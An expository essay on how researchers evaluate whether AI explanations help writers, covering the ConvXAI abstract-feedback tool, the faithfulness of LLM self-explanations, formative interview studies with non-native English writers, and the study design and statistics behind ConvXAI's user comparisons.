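# Evaluating whether AI explanations help writers: study designs, formative studies and measures of understanding

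## What explanations are meant to do for a writer

AI writing tools can score an essay, label the role of each sentence, or propose a rewrite. Some also give explanations, meaning information about why the tool produced a score, label or suggestion, or about what would change it. The idea comes from explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to their users. Researchers test whether writers who see these explanations understand the tool better, judge its suggestions better, produce better texts or become better writers.

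### One sentence, four explanations

*ConvXAI* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a prototype that explains its feedback on research abstracts in a chat window. In the paper's example, a doctoral student has drafted an abstract for a conference on human-computer interaction. The tool labels the third sentence, which begins "In this paper, we examine", as "purpose" and advises the student to replace it with a "background" sentence.

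The system produces its advice in two steps. First, a language model trained on more than 10,000 labelled abstracts about the coronavirus sorts each sentence into one of five categories: background, purpose, method, finding or contribution, and other. A separate algorithm then compares the order of the labels with five typical patterns in the conference's published abstracts and flags sentences that depart from the nearest pattern. The student can ask for several kinds of explanation, most of which cover only the labelling step.

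The model's confidence in "purpose" is about 0.95, so the student learns that the model gave the other four labels little weight. She should not read this as a 95% chance that the label is right, since the model's overall accuracy is about 75%. She also can't tell from the number whether an abstract needs background in its third sentence.

A feature attribution marks the words that most influenced the model's output. Here it marks "examine", "paper", "conversational", "xai", "scientific" and "writing". The first two make sense and give the student part of a rule, because authors often use them to state a purpose. The other four name the paper's topic and could all appear in a background sentence, so the student is left wondering why they mattered.

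She can also look at similar sentences from the conference's past papers. By default the tool retrieves sentences labeled "purpose", but she can ask for "background" ones. These examples are useful as models, though they hardly explain why her own sentence got its label.

Finally, a counterfactual explanation shows how the text would have to change for the model to give a different output. The suggested edit removes "in this paper, we examine" and adds "is yet to be explored" at the end. A second model, GPT-3, writes this version after seeing 25 labelled examples, so the student has to resubmit the abstract to learn whether the labelling model's output changes. The edit also replaces a statement about her paper with a claim about other people's research. If someone has already explored the topic, she would be getting the output she wants by writing something false.

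### Explaining the model and explaining the advice

The student may well want to know why more background would make this a better abstract, which none of the four explains. A supervisor might answer that readers cannot see the point of the study until they know what is missing from earlier work. That answer is a writing rationale, a reason why a change improves the text. The confidence score and the six words are part of a model explanation, an account of how the model reached its output. People call both of them explanations, but the first is right or wrong about the text and the second about the model.

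*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes, for decisions about people, between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons to accept it. The paper illustrates feature attribution with a loan application. The model starts from a base risk of 0.4, adds 0.2 for low income and 0.3 for recent defaults, subtracts 0.1 for a stable job, and arrives at 0.8, which is too high for a loan. This sum fully explains the refusal, but it doesn't establish whether a lender ought to weigh income that way.

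Writers often need the rationale for an AI system's output more than an account of how the model produced it. Sarkar (2024) makes this point about spreadsheets in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, arguing that someone who asks an AI system for a formula needs to know what the formula does much more than how the model generated it.

Current assistants blur the two because they run on large language models (LLMs), which generate text, including the explanations of their own output. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM scores a draft against a rubric, a table of criteria and quality levels. The writer clicks on the level the draft received to read why it was given, clicks on a higher level to read why it was not, and then asks for edits that would reach that higher level. If the answer is that the draft scored low on creativity because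 its imagery is familiar, the writer can take this as an account of the scoring, a reason to revise, or both.

Sarkar argues that an LLM's explanation of a score cannot be an account of how it reached that score. When asked to explain its output, an LLM runs again and predicts more text, without access to the parameters or internal activity behind the first output. The explanation may sound right, but nothing ties it to the process that produced the output. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it reflects how the output arose, and plausibility is much easier to achieve. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave reasons for essay scores that closely resembled human raters' reasons in meaning. This resemblance makes the reasons plausible but doesn't show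 whether they are faithful.

Essay scoring provides some direct evidence that a model's explanation of a score can differ from how it produced the score. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied 25 open models of up to about ten billion parameters as they scored answers from an English test. For each rubric criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary, they located a matching direction in the model's internal activity. They then took answers with deliberately damaged grammar and shifted the model's activity along the grammar direction. This changed the score, but a shift along the vocabulary direction changed it almost as much. Across criteria, the matching direction had an advantage of only about 2% of the effect. A scorer like this might write that a student lost a point for grammar, even though it has no separate internal control for grammar. These were small models without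 instruction training, so the result may not hold for a commercial assistant.

Written reasons can also change when nothing relevant has changed. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open LLMs judge pairs of summaries with the same content, and altered only the labels for the kind of system that had written each one. The judges' explanations changed substantially even when their verdicts did not. The reasons may have stayed the same despite the new wording, but this is a poor sign for anyone who hopes to learn the cause of a verdict from its explanation.

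Still, Sarkar's conclusion looks too strong for newer models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, help an observer predict what the model will do on a slightly different question. The observers were other LLMs, which made predictions with and without the explanation. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 9 of the 30 possible points, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and models' explanations of their own behavior helped more than explanations written by other models. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men, citing a principle of not taking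 active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

Those tasks were yes-or-no questions about patients, employees and the like, so we can infer little from them about feedback on prose. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) looked at something closer to the student's rewrite, edits that LLMs proposed to change their own decisions. Larger models' edits worked more often. Prompting the models to work from a rationale made the edits look better, in that they were smaller and closer to what humans would pick out, but the edits changed the decision less often.

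Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a rationale of uncertain origin be treated as an argument to evaluate. This suits a writing rationale fairly well, since a student can check a claim about missing background against her own abstract without knowing how the model produced it. It does not help her find out what will raise her score. For that she needs an account that is faithful to the model's actual reasoning, and Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

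### From explanation to better writing

Explanations are meant to help a writer understand the tool and so make better decisions about its suggestions. Those decisions should improve the text, and in time the writer should also write better without the tool. Most studies measure only some of these steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

An explanation can make a writer more confident without improving her understanding, as when the student reads the six words, feels that she now sees how the tool works, and concludes that it dislikes the word "xai". *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of model explanations. It found that, across the literature, explanations raised perceived understanding (how well people say they understand) but had mixed effects on tested understanding (how well they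 answer questions or predict the model's output).

Suppose instead that the writer understands the tool well enough to predict that it will label any sentence starting "In this paper, we" as "purpose". She may still follow bad advice because a score of 0.95 looks authoritative and her deadline is tonight, even if she has a good reason to state her aim early in the abstract.

A sound decision can also lead to a worse text. The student rightly judges that her readers need more context, but when she accepts the rewrite, she deletes the only sentence that said what her paper does. Higher scores on the tool's own measures don't guarantee a better text either. In Shen and colleagues' trial, the revised abstracts scored higher on the tool's built-in measures, but a professional editor's ratings of their quality did not rise.

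A better text doesn't always mean that the writer has improved. If a student's abstract improved because she pasted in GPT-3's sentence, her next abstract may have the same fault. Another student might reject the rewrite, submit a clumsy version of her own, and still learn something about the order of an abstract that she remembers for years.

### Why writing is hard to evaluate

Most experiments on AI assistance have involved tasks that are easier to study than writing. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys studies in which people predict, with a model's help, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year or whether a patient has a disease. It excludes studies of co-creation. In many of the tasks it covers, the researcher knows the correct answer and can count how often an explanation leads people towards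 it or away from it.

There is no single correct way to revise an abstract. The student could add context to the first sentence, shorten the aim or leave everything alone, and three good editors might each prefer a different version. The reasons for a revision also vary. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people who label hate speech give different explanations depending on their backgrounds and values, and that comparing these with a single reference explanation reduces several valid views to one standard. It would be easy to make the same mistake when evaluating explanations of style feedback.

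Writers also have their own purposes and voice. The student might reject a good suggestion because it doesn't sound like her, or because she wants a blunt opening. A study that counts accepted suggestions would record this as a failure of the explanation, even though the explanation may have helped her see that she could ignore the advice. Bai and colleagues address part of the problem by letting writers define their own criteria. But they also cite earlier work on criteria drift, in which evaluators add, split and revise their criteria as they see more outputs. A writer's criteria may therefore change during a session.

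A draft changes with every round of revision, and the tool's labels and advice change with it, whereas a loan applicant's file stays the same while someone decides on it. Two students who start from the same abstract will soon be reading different suggestions with different explanations. By the final version, it is very hard to tell which explanation, if any, affected the result.

### Three levels of evaluation and two designs

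Given these difficulties, researchers have to choose how closely a study should resemble real writing. They usually describe this choice using the three levels from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017).

In application-grounded evaluation, real people do the real task. For the abstract tool, this would mean students revising abstracts that they intend to submit. In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, researchers judge a homework-hint system by its final outcome, whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the system with explanations that humans produce, which for a student might be a supervisor's comments in the margin. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they give the strongest evidence that a tool works.

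Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. Participants may pick the better of two explanations, say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, or predict the model's output on a new input, which is called forward simulation. For example, a participant could read the six-word attribution and then predict the model's labels for ten new sentences in a few minutes, without writing an abstract. The predictions would be good evidence of how well the participant understands the model, but almost no evidence of whether the explanation improves their writing.

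Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces human participants with a computed proxy for quality, such as how often a counterfactual rewrite actually changes the label. *FeedEval* (2026) applies this approach to essay feedback by having small LLMs revise essays in place of students, then measuring the improvement with a trained scoring model. The method is cheap and repeatable, though the paper acknowledges that validation with real students is ultimately necessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate for kinds of model that human experiments have already validated, but they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

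In a within-subjects design, each participant uses every system being compared. Shen and colleagues had 13 participants try both their chat window and a version that showed all the explanations in a side panel. Seven started with the chat and six with the panel, so that practice and fatigue would not favour either one. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences in writing skill largely cancel out, and a small study can detect differences between the systems that it would otherwise miss. The weakness is carry-over, because a student who has worked out from one system what triggers the label "purpose" still knows it when she tries the other.

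A between-subjects design assigns each participant to only one condition, as Bai and colleagues did with 48 writers in their revision experiment. Nothing carries over between conditions, but one group may happen to contain the better writers, so the researcher needs to recruit more participants or measure their skill beforehand. This design is usually safer for studying unaided performance, because the study is trying to measure what writers retain after using the tool.

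## Formative studies: finding out what writers need explained

Before researchers can test an explanation, they have to decide what it should explain. If they guess, they may build the wrong thing, so many start with a formative study. This is a small study, often with interviews, to find out what a system should do before they build or finish it. The student whose third sentence got the label "purpose" might want to know how sure the model is, what a good "background" sentence looks like, or whether she can safely ignore the advice.

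### How researchers run a formative study

Researchers first choose participants who resemble the tool's future users. For a tool that comments on abstracts, this means people who write abstracts, preferably with different amounts of experience, because a new master's student and a professor are likely to get stuck in different places.

Researchers often ask participants to bring their own drafts, because writers know what they meant and will notice when the advice gets it wrong. But each draft has different problems, so it is hard to tell whether two participants disagreed about the tool or simply had different drafts. Giving everyone the same text solves this, though participants won't care much about improving it.

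Participants think aloud while they work, saying what they are reading, wondering and deciding. The researcher hears about points of confusion as they happen, including small ones that participants would forget by the end of the session. Talking also slows people down, so they may weigh an explanation more carefully than they otherwise would.

Watching people work can also reveal what they don't report. In *Investigating How Computer Science Researchers Design Their Co-Writing Experiences With AI*, Monge Roffarello, Calò and colleagues (2025) observed 19 researchers working on their own current papers and interviewed them afterwards, partly to avoid relying on self-reports alone. They saw some participants accept a grammar checker's suggestions to reach a perfect score, a habit people might not think to mention in an interview.

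In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher plays the part of software that does not exist yet. The participant types a question, the hidden or visible researcher replies as the system would, and the team learns what people ask before anyone has programmed the answers. However, a human can make sense of a vague question and knows when to keep quiet, so participants may approve of a conversation that no software could hold. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, describe a recent example by Yin and colleagues, in which one person imitated an AI system and offered suggestions while another wrote a story. The suggestions helped creativity, but the study did not establish how a working system would recognise the right moment to offer one.

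Finally, the researchers turn participants' remarks into requirements. They transcribe the sessions, label the relevant passages, group the labels into themes and rewrite the themes as things the system should do. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) grouped 315 labels from 15 interviews into five themes. The last step, rewriting themes as requirements, takes the most judgement. If a participant says "this is too much at once", the team could cut some of the explanations, shorten them, put them in a better order or move them into a chat window.

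### What seven researchers wanted from an explaining chatbot

Shen and colleagues ran a formative study before they finished the abstract-writing tool. The seven participants all worked in research on human-computer interaction, language technology or AI. They were an assistant professor, two doctoral students, an incoming master's student and three scientists or engineers from industry. On a video call, each participant thought aloud while trying to improve a draft abstract, either one they had brought or one the researchers supplied.

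They used an early version of the tool with two working models, one that labelled each sentence and one that scored how well its style matched the conference's published papers. Participants could click buttons for eight kinds of explanation or type their own questions. Four of the eight covered the system as a whole: the training data, the range of style scores, how common each label was and the type of model. The other four were those the student could get for her third sentence. A researcher with several years' experience of explanation methods acted as the chat agent, so this was a partial Wizard-of-Oz study.

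All seven participants liked having several kinds of explanation, but the number of options often overwhelmed them. Shen and colleagues drew four requirements from the sessions.

The first requirement was that the tool should be "multifaceted", with explanations of several types and formats. One participant could tell that the system had many explanations but could not take them all in, and wanted the big picture first with the option of going deeper. The requirement therefore also said that the tool should not show everything at once.

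"Controllability" means that the tool answers the question the writer asked and lets her adjust the answer, for example by choosing how many words to highlight. The idea came from a participant who said they spent so long working out what each explanation meant that they forgot what they wanted to write. This is probably the most useful remark in the study, because the explanations distracted the writer from the abstract they were supposed to help with.

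A third participant said they would probably ask first for a rewrite of the sentence as "background". If the rewrite was poor, they would look at published background sentences and write their own version. The researchers called this "context-aware drill-down", meaning that the tool should keep track of what the writer is working on, so that the writer can ask a follow-up question without starting again.

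"Mixed-initiative" means that either side can lead the conversation, so the tool should sometimes propose a next step. The evidence for this requirement is weaker, because the paper gives only an example question, in which someone without a clear goal asks which sentence to look at first, and does not link it to any participant. Shen and colleagues had combined the feedback with linguistic theories of conversation, in which speakers take turns leading. The requirement is sensible, but we can't tell how many of the seven felt the need for it.

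The researchers also assumed a chat format. Their early version already had a conversation panel, and they were asking how to design a good one. A writer who feels overwhelmed by eight buttons might be just as happy with a short, well-ordered list as with a chat, but these sessions couldn't have tested this.

### Judging a suggestion without an explanation

Another approach is to watch how people manage when a tool gives few reasons or none. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers*, interviewed 15 people, most of them Korean-speaking students. Each participant chose one of six situations, such as asking a boss for a week off to attend a friend's wedding abroad, and wrote an email with their everyday tools while thinking aloud. Twelve used Grammarly, and several used tools that offer multiple paraphrases of a sentence for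 the writer to choose from.

That choice was the main difficulty. One participant worried that "apply for leave" might sound like resigning. Another could not tell whether a question to an advisor sounded polite or rude. Participants with stronger English found it easier to choose. To use these tools, writers must judge tone and nuance, which many non-native speakers want help with.

The participants coped in several ways. Eight looked for sentences written by people, in dictionaries, example databases or published papers. One of them searched YouTube for lessons on a phrase, and trusted these more than a dictionary because the teacher's face, subscriber count and comments were visible. Four valued written explanations like Grammarly's or wished for them. Three relied on statistics, such as the number of Google results for a phrase. Two mentioned confidence scores, including one who had stopped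 using a paraphrasing tool because it didn't show which suggestion was best. Seven said they had given up on getting a satisfactory result.

The researchers sketched four interfaces in response:

- a confidence score next to each suggestion
- example sentences from credible sources
- a chart comparing how often people use the original and the suggested wording
- a short written explanation of the suggestion

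Only the confidence score is clearly an explanation of the model. The examples and the chart are evidence about English, and would be just as useful if a friend had made the suggestion. This fits Sarkar's point that people mostly need to understand the output, not the model. Kim, Kim and colleagues also saw problems with their proposals, since a model can be confident and wrong, search results can mislead, and an explanation in English may be hard to read for the people who most need it.

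### What people used once they had the choice

The next step was to build the aids and see whether people used them. In *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2024) analysed the same 15 interviews again and produced a different list of requirements. It included a need that was missing from the four sketches. Five participants had checked suggestions by translating them back into their first language.

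The researchers then built a tool that offered four paraphrases of any text the writer selected, with a button for each of five aids. Each aid opened only when the writer clicked its button, so the log showed which aids writers chose to open. The 22 participants were Korean-speaking university students whose English ranged from elementary to upper intermediate. They first practised choosing paraphrases with at most one aid at a time. Then they spent about 20 minutes writing an academic email with all five aids available. Afterwards, they rated the aids and talked with a researcher about recordings of their sessions.

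| Aid | What the writer sees | Average uses each time a writer asked for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | A Korean version of each suggestion | 0.56 |
| AI score | A percentage for the quality of each suggestion | 0.46 |
| AI explanation | A note on tone and suitable contexts | 0.37 |
| Frequency | Charts of how often a phrase occurs in American English | 0.11 |
| Example sentences | Up to ten published sentences containing a phrase | 0.08 |

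Participants opened at least one aid in 193 of the 258 cases when they asked for paraphrases, and those with weaker English used more aids. Fifteen participants said they first narrowed down the suggestions quickly, usually with the score or the translation. They used the written explanation and the other aids when they wanted to look more closely at the few that remained.

Participants trusted the example sentences most but used them least, and opened the AI score almost half the time despite trusting it least. The examples took effort to use because they were in English and, as one participant complained, did not give the answer. The score could be read in a second, and six people used it to break ties. One participant thought it reflected correctness and kept accepting and rephrasing suggestions until the scores passed 90. Scores were actually higher for paraphrases that kept the original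 meaning while changing the wording, so a higher number did not mean better English.

In the interviews, looking up sentences written by people had been the most common strategy. One likely reason for the difference is that those participants had nothing quicker than dictionaries. A workaround shows that someone has a problem, but a different solution may suit them better. The groups also differed in proficiency, since six of the original 15 rated their English as proficient, including one who relied on a dictionary's example sentences, and the later study excluded anyone at that level. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of value, because a single example sentence that settles an important phrase may be worth more than 20 glances at a score. Since everyone had the aids, the study doesn't show how well these writers would have chosen without them.

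### Seeing a change without knowing the reason

Many tools show their edits clearly but leave the writer to work out the reasons. One is PeerPen, which helps people reply to posts in online mental health communities. Its "Improve" button proposes separate changes to a reply, with the old words struck through in red and the new ones in green. Kim and colleagues hoped these edits would help people see how to write more supportively. In sessions of about an hour, 15 participants each replied to four or five real posts while thinking aloud. Five said the tool had widened what they could say, for example by giving them phrases they would not have thought of.

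PeerPen gave no reasons for its changes, so participants had to infer them by comparing the two versions. Suppose it replaces "You should see a therapist" with "Have you been able to talk to anyone about this?" The writer can see what changed but can't tell whether the aim was to sound less bossy, to invite a reply or to avoid giving medical advice, so she has little to apply to her next reply. Kim and colleagues suggest adding short, optional notes explaining, for instance, that an edit acknowledges the person's feelings or softens the advice.

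The distinction is good, but the interviews support it only weakly. The paper quotes a participant who wanted to choose which parts of the reply the tool would change, which is a request for control. Another participant struggled to work out what the red and green text meant. Neither asked for a reason, and the study did not include a version that gave reasons for comparison. The interviews about paraphrasing tools provide more direct evidence, since one participant did not know why a tool had changed a sentence and another wished the tool gave a reason.

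Writers may need more than a good reason for a suggestion. Zhang and colleagues' system phrased its suggestions as questions, such as how the writer might support a claim. One participant said that a hint about something missing doesn't help a writer who has never heard of it, so she needed the tool to tell her what it was.

Other writers already know the reason for a correction and don't want to be interrupted. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, interviewed 15 writers and reviewed 109 papers on AI writing tools. The writers wanted suggestions they could refuse, the final say over the text, and a way to switch the AI off. A novelist who joins sentences with commas on purpose wanted to be able to turn off that correction, and explaining the comma rule would only interrupt them again.

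### How recruitment shapes the requirements

The ConvXAI participants came from the research fields that produce such tools, so they may have asked for settings and follow-up questions that a biology student wouldn't think of. But their self-rated knowledge of machine learning ranged from "never heard about" it to expert on a five-point scale, and three of the seven chose one of the two lowest levels. One of those three was a senior applied scientist, so participants may have interpreted the scale differently.

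Participants' technical expertise matters more for some findings than for others. Going by the paper's numbering, the participant who forgot what they wanted to write was an applied scientist who said they knew a lot about machine learning. If the explanations could overload this person, they would probably overload a beginner too. But we learn much less from the study about which terms a beginner would misunderstand, or what they would ask without buttons that suggested questions. Monge Roffarello and colleagues deliberately chose computer scientists as early adopters who could serve as a baseline. They acknowledge that such people may overestimate what the tools can do or undervalue traditional ways of writing.

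What writers want from AI also depends on what they are writing. Reza and colleagues found that academic and non-fiction writers mainly wanted to own their ideas and were fairly happy to let AI help with the wording, while fiction writers cared more about their sentences. One interviewee guarded every sentence of a novel but was willing to hand over most of the writing of a research paper. Researchers could easily conclude from a formative study with seven academics that writers welcome a ready-made rewrite, and could conclude the opposite from one with seven novelists.

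Interviews miss some views. Several mental health communities refused to let the PeerPen team recruit there, and some people who objected to the idea declined to take part. The 15 people who did take part also raised serious objections, but they were willing to try the tool.

### What a small sample can reveal

Suppose 30% of a tool's future users would run into a certain problem. If researchers pick seven future users at random, the chance that at least one will run into it is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. For a problem that affects 5% of users, the chance falls to about 30%, and even with 15 participants it is only 54%. With a small study, researchers will therefore find most of the common problems but miss many of the rare ones, assuming the participants are typical and the researchers notice what goes wrong.

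Small samples are much worse at showing how common something is. Eight of the 15 participants in the paraphrasing interviews looked for sentences written by people. If the 15 had been a random sample of non-native speakers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. They were volunteers recruited through social media, so the uncertainty is greater than this range suggests. The counts are safer to read as a list of things people do than as a ranking.

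At this stage a list is often what the designers need. If one person loses track of her abstract, the team knows the design can have this effect and can fix it while changes are still easy to make. Those 15 participants received about $27 each, or roughly $400 in total, whereas the finished ConvXAI system took about 10,800 lines of code. A survey of a thousand people would give more accurate percentages, but it could cover only needs the researchers had already thought of. The larger sample becomes worthwhile later, when the team has two designs and wants to know which works better.

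### From stated needs to later use

Writers find it hard to predict what will help them, so interviewing more people would not solve every problem. Zhang and colleagues asked 16 employees of a large software company to design AI partners for their own writing and use them for a week. Participants chose each partner's role and when it should step in. Some imagined the finished piece and asked what expertise it would need, while others planned around their own weaknesses. They created 54 partners but used 35 of them in only one session. They also ignored 58% of the partners' 1,100 offers of help.

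These figures don't mean that most of the plans failed, since a partner with expertise in Indian pricing has no role in a short story, and participants often ignored an offer because they were in the middle of a thought. Still, even people planning for themselves, shortly before they wrote, could only partly foresee what they would want. Needs can also change with practice. Shen and colleagues later saw users ask for different explanations as they became familiar with the tool.

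Since writers' stated needs are uncertain, researchers have to test the requirements as well as the system. These tests can easily become circular. A team hears that writers want the tool to suggest next steps, builds a tool that does so, and asks new participants whether it helps them decide what to ask next. They will probably say yes. Shen and colleagues' later comparison had this weakness, because participants rated both systems on qualities taken from the four requirements, and the researchers had designed the rival system without two of them. Such ratings are a fair check that the team built what it intended. To find out whether the requirement was worth meeting, the team needs a measure that could show it wasn't, such as whether writers still lose track of what they wanted to say. The click logs from the paraphrasing study were such a measure. The interviews had suggested that writers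 needed example sentences, but the logs showed that writers used them less than any other aid.

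## Comparing two ways of presenting explanations

Shen and colleagues built the four requirements from their formative study into a finished system, ConvXAI, and compared it with another system, SelectXAI. Both systems used the same models to comment on an abstract and offered the same ten kinds of explanation. They differed mainly in how writers accessed the explanations.

In ConvXAI, the writer asks for one explanation at a time in a chat window. The chat opens with a list of advice, keeps track of the sentence under discussion and suggests what to ask next. In SelectXAI, the writer selects a sentence and presses a button to load all the explanations in a panel beside the text. Each explanation has its own button to show or hide it.

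Both are early systems. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, labelled the sentences, GPT-2 scored their style, and GPT-3 wrote the counterfactual versions. Today's models would write better sentences, but comparing two interfaces still raises the same study design problems.

### Thirteen writers rate both systems

For the first task, the researchers recruited 13 people with experience of research writing through university mailing lists. In a session of an hour and a half, each person watched a demonstration, explored both systems, and then rated each one on seven qualities from 1 to 5. Twelve of them worked on their own drafts or published papers. These are six of the seven results:

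| What participants rated | Chat | Panel | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped them understand why they got the feedback | 4.07 | 3.69 | 0.036 |
| Helped them improve their writing | 4.00 | 3.53 | 0.019 |
| Gave explanations easily and naturally | 4.00 | 3.30 | 0.008 |
| Offered enough explanations | 4.23 | 3.31 | 0.007 |
| Helped them work out what to ask | 4.23 | 3.77 | 0.001 |
| Let them adjust the explanations | 4.08 | 3.46 | 0.014 |

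The chat scored higher on the seventh quality too. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two systems were equal, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

The first row measures perceived understanding. Nobody had to predict a label or answer a question about the tool, so we don't know whether the chat users understood it any better. The fourth row suggests that such ratings can be misleading. Participants rated the chat much higher for offering enough explanations, although both systems offered the same ten kinds. They may have meant that they could find the right one more easily. Nine of the 13 felt overwhelmed by the panel and complained about having to click through all its buttons.

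A bigger problem with the second row is that only three of the 13 participants revised their abstracts. Those three fixed the issues the tool had flagged, and its comments disappeared when they resubmitted. The other ten had little reason to rework abstracts they had already published. So most of the people who rated how much each system improved their writing were guessing how much it would help.

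One participant said the chat slowed them down and gave them time to think about what they wanted explained. Another would check the model's confidence first and ignore the advice if it was low. Nine preferred the chat for improving their writing. People who knew less about AI found it harder to learn, though, because they couldn't see what it could answer, whereas the panel showed all its explanations.

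### How much the ratings can support

If the systems were equal and the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.007.

Neither of the main results, on understanding and on improving the writing, meets this threshold. The rating for working out what to ask does, and the one for offering enough explanations is right at the threshold. The correction is probably too strict here, because the seven ratings weren't independent. Someone who enjoys the chat will tend to rate it higher on everything. For the same reason, seven ratings in the chat's favour are much weaker evidence than seven separate findings would be.

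The differences are also small. For perceived understanding, the thirteen ratings average 4.07 in one condition and 3.69 in the other, which makes totals of 53 and 48, a difference of five points. The most consistent pattern that would produce this difference is five people rating the chat one point higher and the other eight rating both the same. If each of those five had been equally likely to favor either presentation, all five would have favored the same one about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵).

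The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two ratings. By the reasoning above, an exact two-sided version can't give a p-value below about 0.06 for a five-point difference. The reported 0.036 must come from a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the chat's favour, or from an approximation that is unreliable with so few people.

The p-value of 0.001 in the table is probably a mistake, because it belongs to a difference of six points, for which even an exact one-sided test can't give a value below about 0.016. Two other p-values (0.007 and 0.008) are close to the corrected threshold, but neither is clearly below it. The study is decent evidence that these 13 people liked the chat more, but weak evidence for any particular benefit.

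### Eight writers revise the same abstracts

Eight of the 13 returned for a second task, in which they had to revise. (The paper's abstract speaks of 21 users, but it counts these eight twice.) The researchers put them into four pairs by field. Both members of a pair rewrote the same two abstracts by other people, but with the systems swapped:

| | First abstract | Second abstract |
|---|---|---|
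| Writer A | Paper 1, with the chat | Paper 2, with the panel |
| Writer B | Paper 1, with the panel | Paper 2, with the chat |

The swap keeps the comparison fair even if one abstract is easier to improve than the other, or if people do better on their second attempt because they have had practice. Suppose the chat adds 1 point to the quality of a text, and the second abstract always scores 2 points higher than the first. Writer A used the panel on the second abstract, so her chat score is 1 point lower than her panel score. Writer B did the reverse, so the chat score is 3 points higher. The average of −1 and +3 is 1, the chat's true effect.

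This works only if the carry-over is equal in both directions. If a writer learns more from the chat than from the panel, some of the benefit of that learning is credited to the panel when she uses it second. One participant, who used the panel first, said they had struggled with it and then started to enjoy writing with the chat. The chat may have been better, or the participant may have got used to the task.

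The swap can't remove the effect of preferences either. All eight had used both systems before, and anyone who had liked the chat may have put more effort into it the second time.

Shen and colleagues chose the eight papers from recent preprints in the writers' fields. They left out the best-written ones and any that needed specialist knowledge, and used only papers for which they judged the AI's labels and style scores to be correct. This keeps wrong predictions from affecting the comparison, but it makes the test conditions much more favourable than real use. The labelling model is right about 75% of the time, and abstracts at these conferences average roughly six or seven sentences. If its errors were independent, it would label every sentence correctly in only about 15% of abstracts. The second task therefore can't test whether either system helps a writer notice a wrong label, which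 may be the most useful thing an explanation could do.

### More edits, but no better in the editor's view

People submitted their drafts to the tool 10.75 times on average with the chat, compared with 5.38 times with the panel (p = 0.0045). They also changed more of the text with the chat. The average edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn the original into the revision, was 56.9 with the chat and 39.8 with the panel.

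The paper calls these measures of productivity, but a writer who submits eleven times may be polishing or may be stuck. A single well-chosen sentence about the purpose of a study could improve an abstract more than 50 small edits. To find out whether the work paid off, the researchers scored the texts with the grammar checker Grammarly, with the tool's own two models, and with the help of a professional editor:

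| Measure | Original | After panel | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly (1–100) | 84.8 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| Built-in style score (1–5) | just under 3 | 3.05 | 3.18 |
| Built-in structure score (1–5) | 4.19 | 4.75 | 4.31 |
| Editor's rating of quality (1–10) | 6.5 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Editor's rating of structure (1–10) | 6.5 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

The chat did slightly better on Grammarly and style, but the panel did much better on structure. The structure score starts at 5 and loses half a point for each comment the tool makes about sentence order. These scores imply a total of 13 comments for the eight original abstracts, 4 for the panel versions and 11 for the chat versions. Perhaps the chat users' extra edits triggered new comments, or perhaps the users spent their time on style.

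The writers, however, rated the chat one point higher than the panel for improving structure (4.38 against 3.38 out of 5), although by the tool's own measure it had barely helped. The average and spread of the chat ratings are possible only if seven of the eight writers gave it a 4 or a 5 and the eighth gave it a 1.

The editor saw no gain in quality from either system. The structure score rose from 6.5 to 6.63 and the quality score fell from 6.5 to 6.38, but across eight abstracts each change amounts to a single point, which is too small to be meaningful.

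One reason for the disagreement is that the built-in style score measures how typical a sentence is for a conference. GPT-2 calculates how predictable each sentence is, given the papers it was trained on. The researchers sorted these values into five bands, using sentences from 9,935 abstracts at three conferences, with 5 for the most typical. A typical sentence can still be vague, and a sentence can be unusual because it says something new. The writers also saw both built-in scores while they worked and could keep revising until the scores went up, so some gain on those measures was likely whether or not the abstracts got better.

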